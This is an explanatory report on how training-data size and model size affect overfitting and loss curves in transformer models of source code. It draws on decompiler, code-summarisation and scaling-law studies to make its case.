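# Training-data size, model size and overfitting in transformer models of source code

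## Training loss, validation loss and overfitting in models of code

A language model of source code is a neural network that estimates how probable each possible piece of text is at a given point in a program. Programmers use these models to complete code as they type, repair bugs and translate between programming languages. A more specialised use is decompilation, which turns a compiler's low-level instructions back into readable source. Most current models are transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Developers train a transformer on existing code by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers so that it predicts that code better.

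A model of code can lower its training loss in two ways. It can learn regularities that hold in code generally, for instance that an open bracket will close or that a loop's counter appears again in the loop's body. It can also memorize particular functions from the training set nearly word for word, which helps little on new programs. The model overfits when it memorizes more than it generalizes. How soon this happens depends on the amount of training code and the size of the network.

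### Tokens and training functions

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. Compilers also split source code into tokens, but they follow the grammar, so x+1 is always a name, an operator and a number. A model's tokenizer instead splits text based on how often character sequences occur. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, give the example of ".factorial", which one tokenizer splits into ".factor" and "ial". Adding a space after the dot doesn't change what the program does, but the tokens become "." and " factorial".

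Using whole words as tokens would be simpler, but programmers keep inventing names. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 11 million distinct words, a quarter of them occurring only once, in a large collection of Java projects. Over 40% of the vocabulary in the test projects never appeared in the training projects, and a model with a fixed word list cannot write a name that is missing from the list. Using single bytes avoids the problem with a vocabulary of only 256, but it makes sequences very long, and the computation needed to run a transformer grows with the square of the sequence length. The usual compromise is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often until it reaches a chosen vocabulary size. A common keyword ends up as one token and a rarer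 name as several. Whitespace makes up 13 to 18% of the tokens in a code sample, depending on the tokenizer, against about 3% in Wikipedia text (*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, 2026).

Many studies count their training data in whole functions, because a function has a name, inputs and a body that make sense together and is usually short enough to fit into a model's input. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt (2022) had a further reason to use whole functions in *Beyond the C*, whose decompilation experiment varies the number of training functions. Each of their examples pairs source code with the instructions compiled from it. The compiler's debugging records mark where a function's instructions start and end, whereas it is often unclear which instructions belong to a single line.

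The number of functions is only a rough guide to data size. Training functions average about 89 source tokens in Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt's small C set and about 160 in their large one. This report therefore measures data size, D, in tokens, counting every token in the training set once, however many times training repeats it.

### Parameters and three kinds of transformer

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, whose length d is the width of the model, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. Both parts multiply the lists by large matrices, and the entries of those matrices are the parameters that training sets. In the standard layout attention accounts for 4d² parameters per layer and the feed-forward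 part for 8d², so that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, write the model size as

$$N \approx 12 \, n_{\text{layer}} \, d^2.$$

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (Xu, Alon and colleagues, 2022) describes PolyCoder, a family of code models trained on 12 programming languages. The largest has 32 layers and a width of 2,560, for which Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives 2.5 billion parameters, while the developers state 2.7 billion. Most of the difference comes from the embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately leave these out because the loss then follows a cleaner trend. The omission makes a large difference in small models. For the smallest PolyCoder (12 layers, width 768), the formula gives 85 million of a stated 160 million parameters, so anyone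 comparing model sizes across papers needs to check what each count includes.

Transformers for code also differ in what they predict:

- A decoder-only model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Given the start of a binary search, "mid = (left +", it must produce what follows. Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, is of this type.
- An encoder-only model fills gaps. Developers hide some tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. CodeBERT, with 125 million parameters, is an example, useful for classifying code or finding defects more than for writing it.
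- An encoder-decoder model takes in one complete sequence and writes another from left to right, predicting each new token from the whole input and from its own output so far. The decompiler of Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt is an encoder-decoder, with compiled instructions going in and source code coming out.

The loss of a model trained to fill gaps in code cannot be compared with the loss of a model trained to predict the next token, because the gap-filling model is also given the code that follows the gap.

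### What a loss of 0.25 means

The standard measure of error is cross-entropy. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that really stands at position i, the loss over n tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i .$$

The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave the correct token probability 1, 0.69 if it gave it 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. These values use the natural logarithm, so they are in nats. Older work on code often uses logarithms to base 2 and reports the loss in bits, where one bit equals 0.69 nats.

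If the loss is L nats, e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. For a loss of 0.25 nats this is 0.78, so such a model is said to give the correct token a probability of about 78%. The ordinary average can be higher. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens a probability of 0.99 each and a fourth, perhaps the name of a new variable, only 0.38. The ordinary average is 0.84 and the loss is 0.25, almost all of it from the fourth token. By comparison, a model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 has a loss of 10.8.

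*Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured losses of 0.254 to 0.259 on held-out code for the three models trained with the most computation. Xu and colleagues report perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L. Their largest PolyCoder model reached a perplexity of 2.33 on C files, or a loss of 0.85 nats. This loss is not directly comparable with the newer ones, because the test files differ and Xu and colleagues divided the total loss by the number of grammatical tokens so that they could compare models with different tokenizers. Splitting the same text into more tokens lowers the loss per token. Losses can be compared within one study that uses one tokenizer and one held-out set.

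### Three shapes of loss curve

During training, developers track two averages of this kind. Training loss is the error on the examples used to adjust the parameters. Validation loss, which Kaplan and colleagues, like Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt, call test loss, is the error on code not used to adjust them. When the two losses are plotted against training steps (one step is one update of the parameters), the pair of curves takes one of three shapes.

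If training and validation loss are both still falling when training ends, the model is underfitting, and longer training or a larger model would lower the loss further. For example, PolyCoder's validation loss was still falling after 150,000 steps, which took about six weeks on eight GPUs. Xu and colleagues had wanted to train it for 320,000 steps but could not afford to.

Sometimes the training and validation loss curves level off together at similar values. The model then does about as well on new code as on its training code, so memorisation is not the problem, and more data of the same kind would probably help little. The remaining loss is either error that a larger model could remove or unpredictability in the code itself. The curves don't show which, and the practical way to find out is to train a larger model on the same data.

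A model is overfitting when its training loss keeps falling while its validation loss levels off or rises. Further training then improves its predictions on the training functions but not on other code, where they may get worse. Part of the rise in validation loss can come from confident mistakes, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. If the probability of a correct but unfamiliar token drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss on that token rises by 4.6 nats, enough to cancel small gains on many other tokens. The direct remedy is to train on more functions. A smaller model has less room to memorise, but may also learn less.

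### Passes and early stopping

Whether training and validation loss can diverge depends on how often the model sees the same text. PolyCoder trained on 39 billion tokens, which was less than one full pass, or epoch, through its corpus. Apart from copied code, each batch was therefore new to the model, and its training loss approximately measured its performance on unseen code. Runs like this leave little opportunity for overfitting.

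Overfitting starts much earlier on small data sets. Kaplan and colleagues normally trained for 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or nearly six passes over their full collection of 23 billion tokens of English web text. Only their largest models showed signs of overfitting. When they cut the data by a factor of 1,024, to about 20 million tokens, overfitting set in very early. A pass then took only 40 steps, so the full 250,000 steps would have meant more than 6,000 passes.

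The usual defence against overfitting is early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out data stop improving. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt trained their small models this way in a few hours each. Their largest C model was still improving slowly when they ended the run after ten days. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) describes a similar method, which keeps the parameters from the step that did best on validation data and reports results on a third set that played no role in the choice. Without that third set, the reported score is slightly too high because the same data was used to choose the stopping point.

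Early stopping also means that the published loss is the lowest point of the validation curve. The results leave out the later rise in validation loss, so overfitting appears only as a lack of improvement. For example, when Kaplan and colleagues enlarged the model while holding the data fixed, the early-stopped loss fell for a while and then stopped improving.

### Power laws and diminishing returns

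Researchers who compare many finished models plot the final validation loss against data size or model size. Within a wide range the result is close to a power law, which for data size has the form

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\,b}} .$$

E is the irreducible loss, which the formula predicts for unlimited data, and B and b are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. If model size is also limited, the formula has a further term. Doubling D multiplies the second term by 2^(−b), whatever the value of D. Taking logarithms gives ln(L − E) = ln B − b ln D, so plotting L − E against D gives a straight line with slope −b on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

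When each doubling of the training data removes a constant fraction of the reducible loss, each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before. For example, if a model has a loss of 0.40, of which 0.20 is irreducible, and each doubling removes a fifth of the reducible part, four doublings take the loss to 0.36, 0.328, 0.302 and 0.282. The first lowers it by 0.04 and the fourth by about 0.02, but the fourth needs eight times as many new tokens, so each new token lowers the loss by about a sixteenth as much. Real gains can be much smaller. For model size, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law with no irreducible term, in which doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95.

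Such a law describes how loss changes with data or model size when the other is plentiful. Training is data-limited if more data would lower the loss more than more parameters would, and size-limited in the opposite case. A near-straight line over a short range also gives little information about the irreducible loss. Luo and colleagues saw near-straight lines for code, yet two scaling laws they fitted to the same 117 models gave irreducible losses of 0.22 and zero.

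### Why code may behave differently from prose

Kaplan and colleagues worked with English text, and there are reasons to expect different constants for code, which is more repetitive. Syntax explains part of the repetition, since keywords, operators and punctuation form a small closed set and the grammar restricts where each may go. But Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, found that Java remained more repetitive than English even after they had accounted for grammar in several ways. They attribute the remaining difference to programmers choosing familiar idioms because code is hard to read and write. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that, with simple statistical models, Java takes 3 to 4 fewer bits per token than English, which makes it 8 to 16 times more predictable.

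Those figures come from older models and word-like tokens, so their size may not carry over to a transformer with BPE, though their direction seems to. Luo and colleagues also found lower losses on code than on prose, though on separate validation sets. They suggest that because the same patterns recur throughout code, a model needs many additional tokens before it encounters something new.

Much of the repetition is plain copying. Lopes and colleagues, cited in Chopra's *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026), found that 70% of the files on GitHub were clones. *OpenCoder* (2024), which describes building an open code model, reports that file-by-file deduplication could discard about 68% of the Python code left after repository-level deduplication. The newer practice of training on every past version of a file adds more repetition. Chopra measured 306 public repositories and found that the history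 of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code.

A token count can therefore greatly overstate how much distinct code a model has to learn from. Copies also make validation loss unreliable when the same function appears in both the training and validation sets. Allamanis found that 68.7% of the examples in Concode, a data set of single Java methods, were duplicates or near-duplicates, and that duplication can inflate reported performance by up to 100%. In one large Java collection, putting all files of a project on the same side of the split cut the share of test files with a near-copy in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%. If copies remain, a model that has memorised its training functions also scores well on their copies in the validation set, so validation loss can keep falling after the loss on new code has started to rise.

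## What happens to the loss curves as the number of training functions grows

Few published experiments train one kind of code model on very different amounts of code and show the loss curves for each. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt did this in 2022 with their decompiler, on sets ranging from 12,488 to 2 million C functions. Their models overfitted the small sets, while on the large ones training and validation loss fell together. But the runs also differed in other ways, some of which matter a good deal.

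### Two sizes of data set, two sizes of model

A compiler throws away variable names, comments and much of the type information, and it may also rearrange the code. Conventional decompilers rebuild the source with rules that experts wrote by hand, nearly always for C. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt wanted a method that would work for any language with a compiler, so they gave their transformer both the assembly and the source code as plain text, with very little preparation. They removed comments, evened out the whitespace, replaced every quoted string with the same placeholder and split numbers into digits. They trained models for C, Go, Fortran and the functional language OCaml.

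The researchers built a small and a large training set for each language, C and OCaml. The small C set has 12,488 functions from solutions to programming contests and interview exercises. The large one comes from Debian, a Linux distribution whose packages all build the same way, so a script could compile about 50,000 of them. This produced 6 million functions, and the researchers selected 2 million by length. The small OCaml set has 70,348 functions from 119 packages. For the large one, they compiled every package in OPAM, the language's package manager, which produced more than 900,000 functions, and kept the 700,000 that were short enough.

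The smaller of the two models has six encoder and six decoder layers, a width of 512 and between 53 and 77 million parameters, depending on the data set. The larger has twice as many layers, a width of 768 and 187 million parameters. Nearly all of the variation in the smaller model's size comes from the vocabulary. Its layers have about 44 million parameters in every case, and the rest are in the embedding tables. The source and assembly vocabularies together have about 40,000 entries for the small OCaml set and 11,000 for the small C set.

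Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt scored the output by average edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the model's function into the original, divided by the length of the original. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect copy. A Go function that sums a list scored 0.14 because the model had picked different variable names. The measure can be harsh. A C fragment scored 0.84 even though they considered it arguably equivalent to the original, since it printed the same text with a different library function.

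### The curves and the edit distances

For each language, Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt plotted training and validation loss against training steps for the smaller model on the small and large sets, and for the larger model on the large set. On the small sets, validation loss levelled off or began to rise while training loss was still falling. On the large sets, the two losses converged. They conclude that more data mitigates overfitting, but add that the accuracy it brings is limited, even with 2 million functions.

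The table below lists the edit distances next to the sizes. Source tokens per parameter is the number of source tokens in the training set, each counted once, divided by the number of parameters.

| Training set | Functions | Source tokens | Parameters | Source tokens per parameter | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, small | 12,488 | 1.1 million | 53 million | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| C, large | 2,000,000 | 319.5 million | 62 million | 5.2 | 0.55 |
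| C, large | 2,000,000 | 319.5 million | 187 million | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| OCaml, small | 70,348 | 1.6 million | 77 million | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| OCaml, large | 700,000 | 16.7 million | 62 million | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| OCaml, large | 700,000 | 16.7 million | 187 million | 0.09 | 0.60 |

More data lowered the edit distance in both languages. The larger model lowered it further for C but not for OCaml. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt describe a minor improvement from the larger OCaml model, but in their table its edit distance is slightly higher, at 0.60 against 0.59. They may have meant the loss curves, since a small improvement in loss need not lower the edit distance. A difference of 0.01 is too small to mean much.

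Even the best score, an edit distance of 0.46, is modest. Roughly, someone would have to change nearly half of the tokens to recover the original. The errors were uneven, with many functions almost perfect and others completely wrong.

### Functions are a poor unit of data

The large C set has a little under three times as many functions as the large OCaml set, but 19 times as many source tokens. The average training function has 160 source tokens in the large C set and only 24 in the large OCaml set, which is less than two lines of code. Function counts are also misleading for the small sets, where OCaml has almost six times as many functions as C but only 1.4 times as many source tokens.

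The number of parameters per source token fits the results better. In both small-set runs, the model had about 48 parameters per source token and overfitted. On the large OCaml set, the smaller model still had nearly four and the larger model had eleven. Tokens outnumbered parameters only on the large C set, which is also the only set on which the larger model did better. This is suggestive, but two languages are too few to locate a threshold.

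The ratio also depends on whether one counts assembly tokens as well as source tokens. The decompiler reads assembly and writes source, and the large OCaml set has 185 tokens of assembly per function for 24 tokens of source. If one includes the assembly, the large C set is only five times the size of the large OCaml set, and the ratios for the larger model rise to 3.8 for C and 0.8 for OCaml. Source tokens are the better guide to memorising, because the loss measures errors only on source tokens.

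### What else differed between the runs

The two C sets contain different kinds of program, so the 0.60 was measured on contest solutions and the 0.55 on Debian packages. Debian functions are longer on average and probably harder, so the fall of 0.05 may understate the effect of the extra data. For OCaml the bias may run the other way, because the small set allowed functions of up to 5,939 assembly tokens and the large set only those of up to 1,776, which removes some of the longest inputs from the second score. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of functions. That would require training on nested subsets of one collection of code and testing on a single fixed set of held-out functions.

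A smaller problem is that Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt used test accuracy to decide when to stop training the small models and describe no third dataset for the final score, so the scores may be slightly too high. They also don't mention removing duplicate functions, and any duplicates left in the data could also inflate the scores.

The researchers stopped the run with the best result, the larger model on the large C set, after ten days while it was still improving, so its 0.46 may understate what the model could do with this data. Stopping early also makes the loss curves harder to interpret, because the gap between the two losses depends on how often a model repeats its data. With batches of at most 10,000 tokens, a pass over the assembly of the small C set takes about 500 updates, and a pass over the large set about 40,000. In the same computing time, a model therefore trains on each function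 in the large set far fewer times. This may explain some of the agreement between the two losses, and longer training might have opened a gap.

Many of the OCaml training examples were incomplete functions, and some were not even valid OCaml. The extraction program relied on compiler records that link source lines to assembly. This works when a function occupies an unbroken block of lines, but OCaml programmers often write small unnamed functions inside larger ones, which breaks up the block. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt think this is the likely reason for the poor OCaml results. If so, the 0.59 and 0.60 may reflect a floor that neither more data of this kind nor a larger model would lower, because nothing in the assembly determines where a faulty extraction cut the source. Alternatively, 16.7 million source tokens may have been too few for 187 million parameters, and the experiment cannot distinguish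 between the two explanations.

These objections apply least to the gap between training and validation loss within a single run, since it doesn't depend on comparing scores from different test code. The results also come from older models trained from scratch. Later decompilers used more functions, about 4 million for *SLaDe* (2023), or started from pretrained models, as in *Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025).

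### Why memorising pays less as functions are added

A transformer can memorise meaningless labels for code. In *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Alipour and colleagues (2021) trained six kinds of model on Java, Python and Ruby code, then repeated the training with random noise added to the data. One model was a plain transformer with 26 million parameters, trained to find misused variables in about 1.8 million Python examples. Its training curves with meaningless labels, which it could fit only by memorising them, were almost indistinguishable from those with real labels. A falling training loss is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything general.

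The model can always memorise, but memorising a function gains less as the number of functions grows. Training moves the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average loss over the training tokens. Suppose every function has 100 tokens, and memorising the odd details of one function lowers the total loss by 20 nats. In a set of 10,000 functions, or a million tokens, this lowers the average loss by 0.00002 nats. A general pattern that saves 20 nats in every hundredth function lowers it by 0.002, a hundred times as much. In a set of 2 million functions, the general pattern still lowers the average by 0.002, because it turns up in the new functions too. Memorising the one function now lowers it by only 0.0000001, so the pattern's advantage has grown from 100-fold to 20,000-fold.

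The model could still gain as much as before by memorising all the functions, but it would have to store 200 times as much detail, and its storage is limited. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small transformers on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement must come from memorisation. The amount stored rose with the size of the data set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They then repeated the experiment on deduplicated English text. Once the training set exceeded what the model could store, validation loss began to fall, and the model shifted from memorising individual samples to learning general patterns. They suggest that a full model can lower its loss further only by sharing information between examples.

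By a rough calculation that assumes 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller C decompiler could hold about 190 million bits. The source tokens of the small C set need at most 14 million bits, even if each were drawn at random from the vocabulary, so the model could have stored the whole set more than ten times over. By the same worst-case count, the large C set needs up to 4.3 billion bits, while the smaller model could hold about 220 million and the larger about 670 million.

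The worst case is far too pessimistic for real code, because general patterns predict most tokens and a model only has to memorise the rest. PolyCoder's loss on C files is 0.85 nats, or about 1.2 bits per token. At that rate, the large C set leaves roughly 390 million bits to memorise, which is more than the smaller model could hold but not more than the larger one could. The large OCaml set leaves about 20 million bits, which either model could store easily. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since the tokenizers differ and the assembly gives the decompiler extra information.

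Storage alone therefore doesn't explain why the losses converged on the large OCaml set as well. Speed may be part of the answer. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye trained very small transformers to divide whole numbers modulo a prime, and timed two things: how many passes a model needed to answer unseen problems correctly, and how many it needed to memorise an equal amount of random data. The time to memorise depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

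$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12 \, e^{11.1 f} \text{ passes.}$$

Data that fill a tenth of a model's capacity take about 37 passes to memorise, and data that fill half of it take about 3,100. Adding examples raises f, the fraction of capacity filled, and makes memorising exponentially slower. Even models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training set learned the general solution without memorising first when that was quicker. The constants will not carry over to code. Song and Ye's models stored only 0.785 bits per parameter by a similar measurement, less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues' figure.

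The number of training examples has a further effect when developers use weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that is common in transformer training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point out that a general rule handles new examples without change, so the parameter size it needs stays the same as the training set grows, while a memorised solution has to grow with nearly every example. Below some critical number of examples, memorising reaches a low loss with smaller parameters than the general rule, and above that number the reverse is true. They tested this by taking a network that had already learned the general rule and continuing to train it on a much smaller set. Its accuracy on unseen examples collapsed as it went back to memorising. This is good evidence that the number of examples can cause the switch, because the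 network started with the general rule and lost it.

Both of these experiments used tasks with one exact rule, which a network either learns or doesn't. Code has many partial patterns, from the form of a loop header to the idioms of one library, and each is common in some programs and absent from others. Each pattern probably has its own critical number of examples. A model trained on 12,488 functions would learn the common patterns and memorise much of the rest, then learn rarer patterns one after another as functions are added. Loss would therefore improve gradually, as the power laws describe, rather than in the sudden jump seen in the toy tasks.

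On a small training set, the model can easily memorise functions, which keeps lowering training loss without improving its predictions on other code. On a large set, the model lowers training loss mostly by learning patterns that many functions share, so validation loss falls too. Training loss ends up higher than on a small set because the model can no longer memorise all the functions. Comparing runs by training loss alone would therefore favour the model trained on less data, even though it predicts new code less well.

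The curves may not approach this state smoothly. Morris and colleagues found that validation loss rose as the training set grew towards the model's capacity and fell quickly only once the training set exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. They trained for a fixed one million steps. Early stopping would probably hide much of the bump, but the possibility of one is a reason not to infer a trend from two small data sets.

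### Data size in smaller steps

Two other studies of decompiled code trained on varying fractions of a fixed dataset. In *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021) describe DIRTY, a transformer that restores the original variable names and types in the output of a conventional decompiler. They trained it on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of a set of about 719,000 distinct C functions from GitHub and measured how often the predicted type exactly matched the original.

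| Test functions | Accuracy with 20% of the data | Accuracy with 100% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67.9% | 75.8% |
| Also in the training set | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Not in the training set | 48.0% | 56.4% |

Chen and colleagues stress that the relative gain was much larger on functions outside the training set, 17.5%. In percentage points the two gains are close, 8.4 for unseen functions and 7.6 for seen ones. The gain on seen functions is a little surprising, since these are meant to be functions the model was already trained on. Part of the reason may be that the smallest training set, a fifth of the data, presumably contained fewer of them, most of which are common library code. Some test functions that count as seen would then have been new to the model trained on that set.

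Accuracy dropped most sharply when the data shrank from 40% to 20% of the full set. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern because the steps are equal in size, so going from 20% to 40% doubles the data, while going from 80% to 100% adds only a quarter. Adding data also raised accuracy more than adding parameters. Going from 40 million to 167 million parameters on the full set raised accuracy by 1.3 points, from 74.5% to 75.8%, while five times as much data raised it by 7.9 points. DIRTY does not test the shape of the loss curves, since Chen and colleagues report accuracy and not loss, but it offers a cleaner comparison than the 2022 experiment because all its code comes from one source.

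In *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023), Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. Their model, BinT5, writes a one-sentence English description of a decompiled function. They trained it on about 80% of a collection of 214,587 pairs of functions and descriptions. They scored its output with BLEU-4, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences the output shares with a human-written description. BinT5 scored 58.8 on decompiled code when trained on the full training set, and only slightly lower when trained on a half or a quarter of it.

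However, Al-Kaswan and colleagues built BinT5 by fine-tuning CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter model already trained on a large body of source code. They suggest this pretraining is one reason so few examples were enough. Another reason they suggest is that the collection contains many duplicates, so half of it holds much more than half of the distinct functions. But they ran the same test on a deduplicated version and don't mention a different result, so pretraining looks like the more important reason. The curve can be flat here even though training data matters, because the model had already learned most of what it needed from code outside the collection.

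Adding poor data hurt performance. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues relaxed their rules for choosing descriptions, the collection more than doubled to about 480,000 examples, but the score on decompiled code fell to 33.3. Some of that drop may come from noisier descriptions in the test set, but the additional functions did not make up for the loss of quality. The badly extracted OCaml functions also suggest that more data does not make up for poor quality.

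### Curves that never separate

For PolyCoder (2022), Xu and colleagues trained models of 160 million, 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same 39 billion tokens, or about 244, 98 and 14 tokens per parameter. Even the largest model had roughly 700 times as many tokens per parameter as the decompiler trained on the small C set. Training and validation loss did not separate as they did in the decompiler's run.

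The validation loss of all three models was still falling at the last step, which Xu and colleagues took as a sign of underfitting. They had a second reason in the learning rate, which is the size of each parameter update. Developers usually shrink it towards the end of training, and Xu and colleagues had compressed this schedule to fit their shortened run. When updates shrink early, a model has less time to make large improvements, and its loss curve flattens sooner. A validation loss that was still falling under this schedule therefore suggests that the models could still have improved a good deal.

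Longer training did not help models of every size equally. The researchers compared the models after 100,000 and 150,000 steps on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. The 2.7-billion-parameter model improved on every measure. The 400-million-parameter model improved less, and it got worse on one measure, the share of problems solved in at least one of 100 attempts. "Underfitting" therefore has two meanings here. The largest model needed more training, while the 400-million-parameter model was probably near the limit of its size and would have gained more from extra parameters than from extra steps.

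PolyCoder never finished one pass over its data, so its curves don't show what a model of that size would do with repeated passes over fewer functions. The largest C decompiler comes closer to that case, with only 1.7 source tokens per parameter. It was still improving when its run ended, so it too was underfitting.

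## When a larger model helps

Tripling the parameters of Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt's decompiler improved its C output but not its OCaml output, for which it had far less training code. Other experiments with models trained from scratch mostly show the same pattern, in which extra parameters help with millions of examples but tend to add nothing or do some harm with a few tens of thousands. Pretraining makes this pattern much weaker. Developers now fine-tune models with billions of parameters on modest sets of functions, and the larger model usually still does better.

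### Thirteen tasks at two sizes

Elnaggar, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CodeTrans*, tested one encoder-decoder design on six kinds of programming task, which they split by language into 13. The tasks include describing a function in one sentence, writing a commit message (a programmer's short note on what an edit changed) and listing the library calls that would carry out a request in English. The researchers used small, base and large models with 60 million, 220 million and 770 million parameters. They trained only the small and base models from scratch, once for each task, and used scores on validation data to decide when to stop each run.

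The table lists the tasks by training-set size. The scores are variants of BLEU-4, except for program synthesis, which is scored by the percentage of programs that match the reference exactly.

| Task | Training examples | Small, 60 million | Base, 220 million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python summaries | 12,004 | 8.45 | 9.12 | +0.67 |
| Ruby documentation | 24,927 | 9.19 | 8.23 | −0.96 |
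| SQL summaries | 25,671 | 17.55 | 15.00 | −2.55 |
| Commit messages | 26,208 | 39.61 | 38.67 | −0.94 |
| C# summaries | 52,943 | 19.74 | 18.65 | −1.09 |
| JavaScript documentation | 58,023 | 13.70 | 13.17 | −0.53 |
| Program synthesis | 79,214 | 89.43 | 89.65 | +0.22 |
| Java documentation | 164,923 | 16.65 | 17.17 | +0.52 |
| Go documentation | 167,288 | 16.89 | 17.16 | +0.27 |
| PHP documentation | 241,241 | 23.05 | 22.98 | −0.07 |
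| Python documentation | 251,820 | 17.31 | 16.86 | −0.45 |
| Java comments | 470,451 | 37.98 | 38.07 | +0.09 |
| Library (API) calls | 7,475,850 | 68.71 | 70.45 | +1.74 |

With fewer than 60,000 training examples, the base model scored lower than the smaller model on five of six tasks. With more, it scored higher on five of seven, though the differences between 79,000 and 470,000 examples were at most about half a point and went in both directions. The only sizeable gain came with the 7.5 million API examples. The base model had 29 parameters per API example, compared with about 8,600 per SQL example.

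The SQL drop is the largest in the table but also the least reliable, because the test set has only 100 snippets. The C# test set has 108. With so few items, a drop of one or two points could be chance. The drops on Ruby, JavaScript and commit messages are smaller, but they come from test sets of 1,261 to 3,291 items. Python summaries is the exception among the small datasets, and it has the fewest examples of all. Both models scored too low on it to have learned the task well, and the small model went through the data about 97 times, compared with fewer than three for the base model.

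The base models for SQL and C# each reached their best validation score within 500 updates of 32 examples, before completing one pass through their training sets, and more training made the score worse. Elnaggar and colleagues call this overfitting, though it is an odd case because the models had not yet trained on any example twice when their scores peaked. The training examples pair code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with the title of the question, and the models seem to have learned little beyond what such titles look like. For a query that selects a time column, the small model generated a question about the difference of a column in a table, and the base model generated one about the average of a date range.

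On the two largest sets, the base model needed far fewer updates than the small model to reach its best score. It needed 145,000 rather than 840,000 on the API examples, and 80,000 rather than 520,000 on Java comments, with the same number of examples per update. Each base-model update takes roughly four times as much computation, but the base model still used less in total.

The researchers also trained one model of each size on all 13 tasks at once, mixed with 38 million unlabelled pieces of code and English sentences. They plotted validation scores during training for two tasks. On Java comments, with about 470,000 examples, the scores improved greatly with model size, and even the large model was still improving when training ended. Size was clearly the limit for these models, which each had to handle every task. The final test scores, from smallest to largest model, were 20.15, 27.44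 and 34.69, all below the 37.98 that the small model scored when trained on that task alone.

On SQL summaries, the base model did better than the small one. The large model's curve mostly overlapped the base model's, but its score began to fall after 120,000 steps. By a rough count, it had trained on each SQL example about ten times by then. The published test scores don't show this fall because the researchers chose the best checkpoint for each task separately. Those scores rise slightly with size, from 19.15 for the small model to 19.24 for the base model and 19.49 for the large one.

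### From 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters

In *Scaling Laws Behind Code Understanding Model*, Lin and Xie (2024) used larger models and more code. They trained encoder-only models from scratch to fill gaps in functions written in six programming languages, and varied the amount of data, the model size and the length of training one at a time. They measured the loss on held-out functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions from GitHub.

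To study data size, Lin and Xie kept the model at 124 million parameters and drew training sets of 1.9, 3.8, 7.5 and 15 million functions from The Stack, a much larger collection of GitHub code. Test loss fell with each increase in data, roughly following a power law. But every run lasted 100,000 updates, so at the stated batch of 256 functions, the model went through the smallest set about 14 times and the largest fewer than twice. (They also state a total of 26 billion tokens, which implies a batch of 512 and would double both numbers.) The experiment therefore compares new functions with repeated ones for the same amount of computation. This is useful to a developer with a fixed amount of compute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding functions while training on each one equally often.

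Some of the improvement with data size could also come from overlap between the training and test data. CodeSearchNet, the source of the test set, holds GitHub code collected in 2019, and The Stack holds GitHub code from 2015 to 2022. A larger sample of The Stack is more likely to contain copies of the test functions, and Lin and Xie don't describe removing them.

To test the effect of model size, Lin and Xie trained models of 124, 354 and 757 million and 1.5 billion parameters on CodeSearchNet's 1.9 million training functions, again for 100,000 updates. The loss fell with each increase in size, but noticeably more slowly beyond 354 million parameters. They suggest that 1.9 million functions were too few to train the larger models fully. This is plausible because each input holds at most 512 tokens, so the whole set has at most about 960 million tokens, or 2.7 per parameter for the 354-million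 model and 0.64 for the largest.

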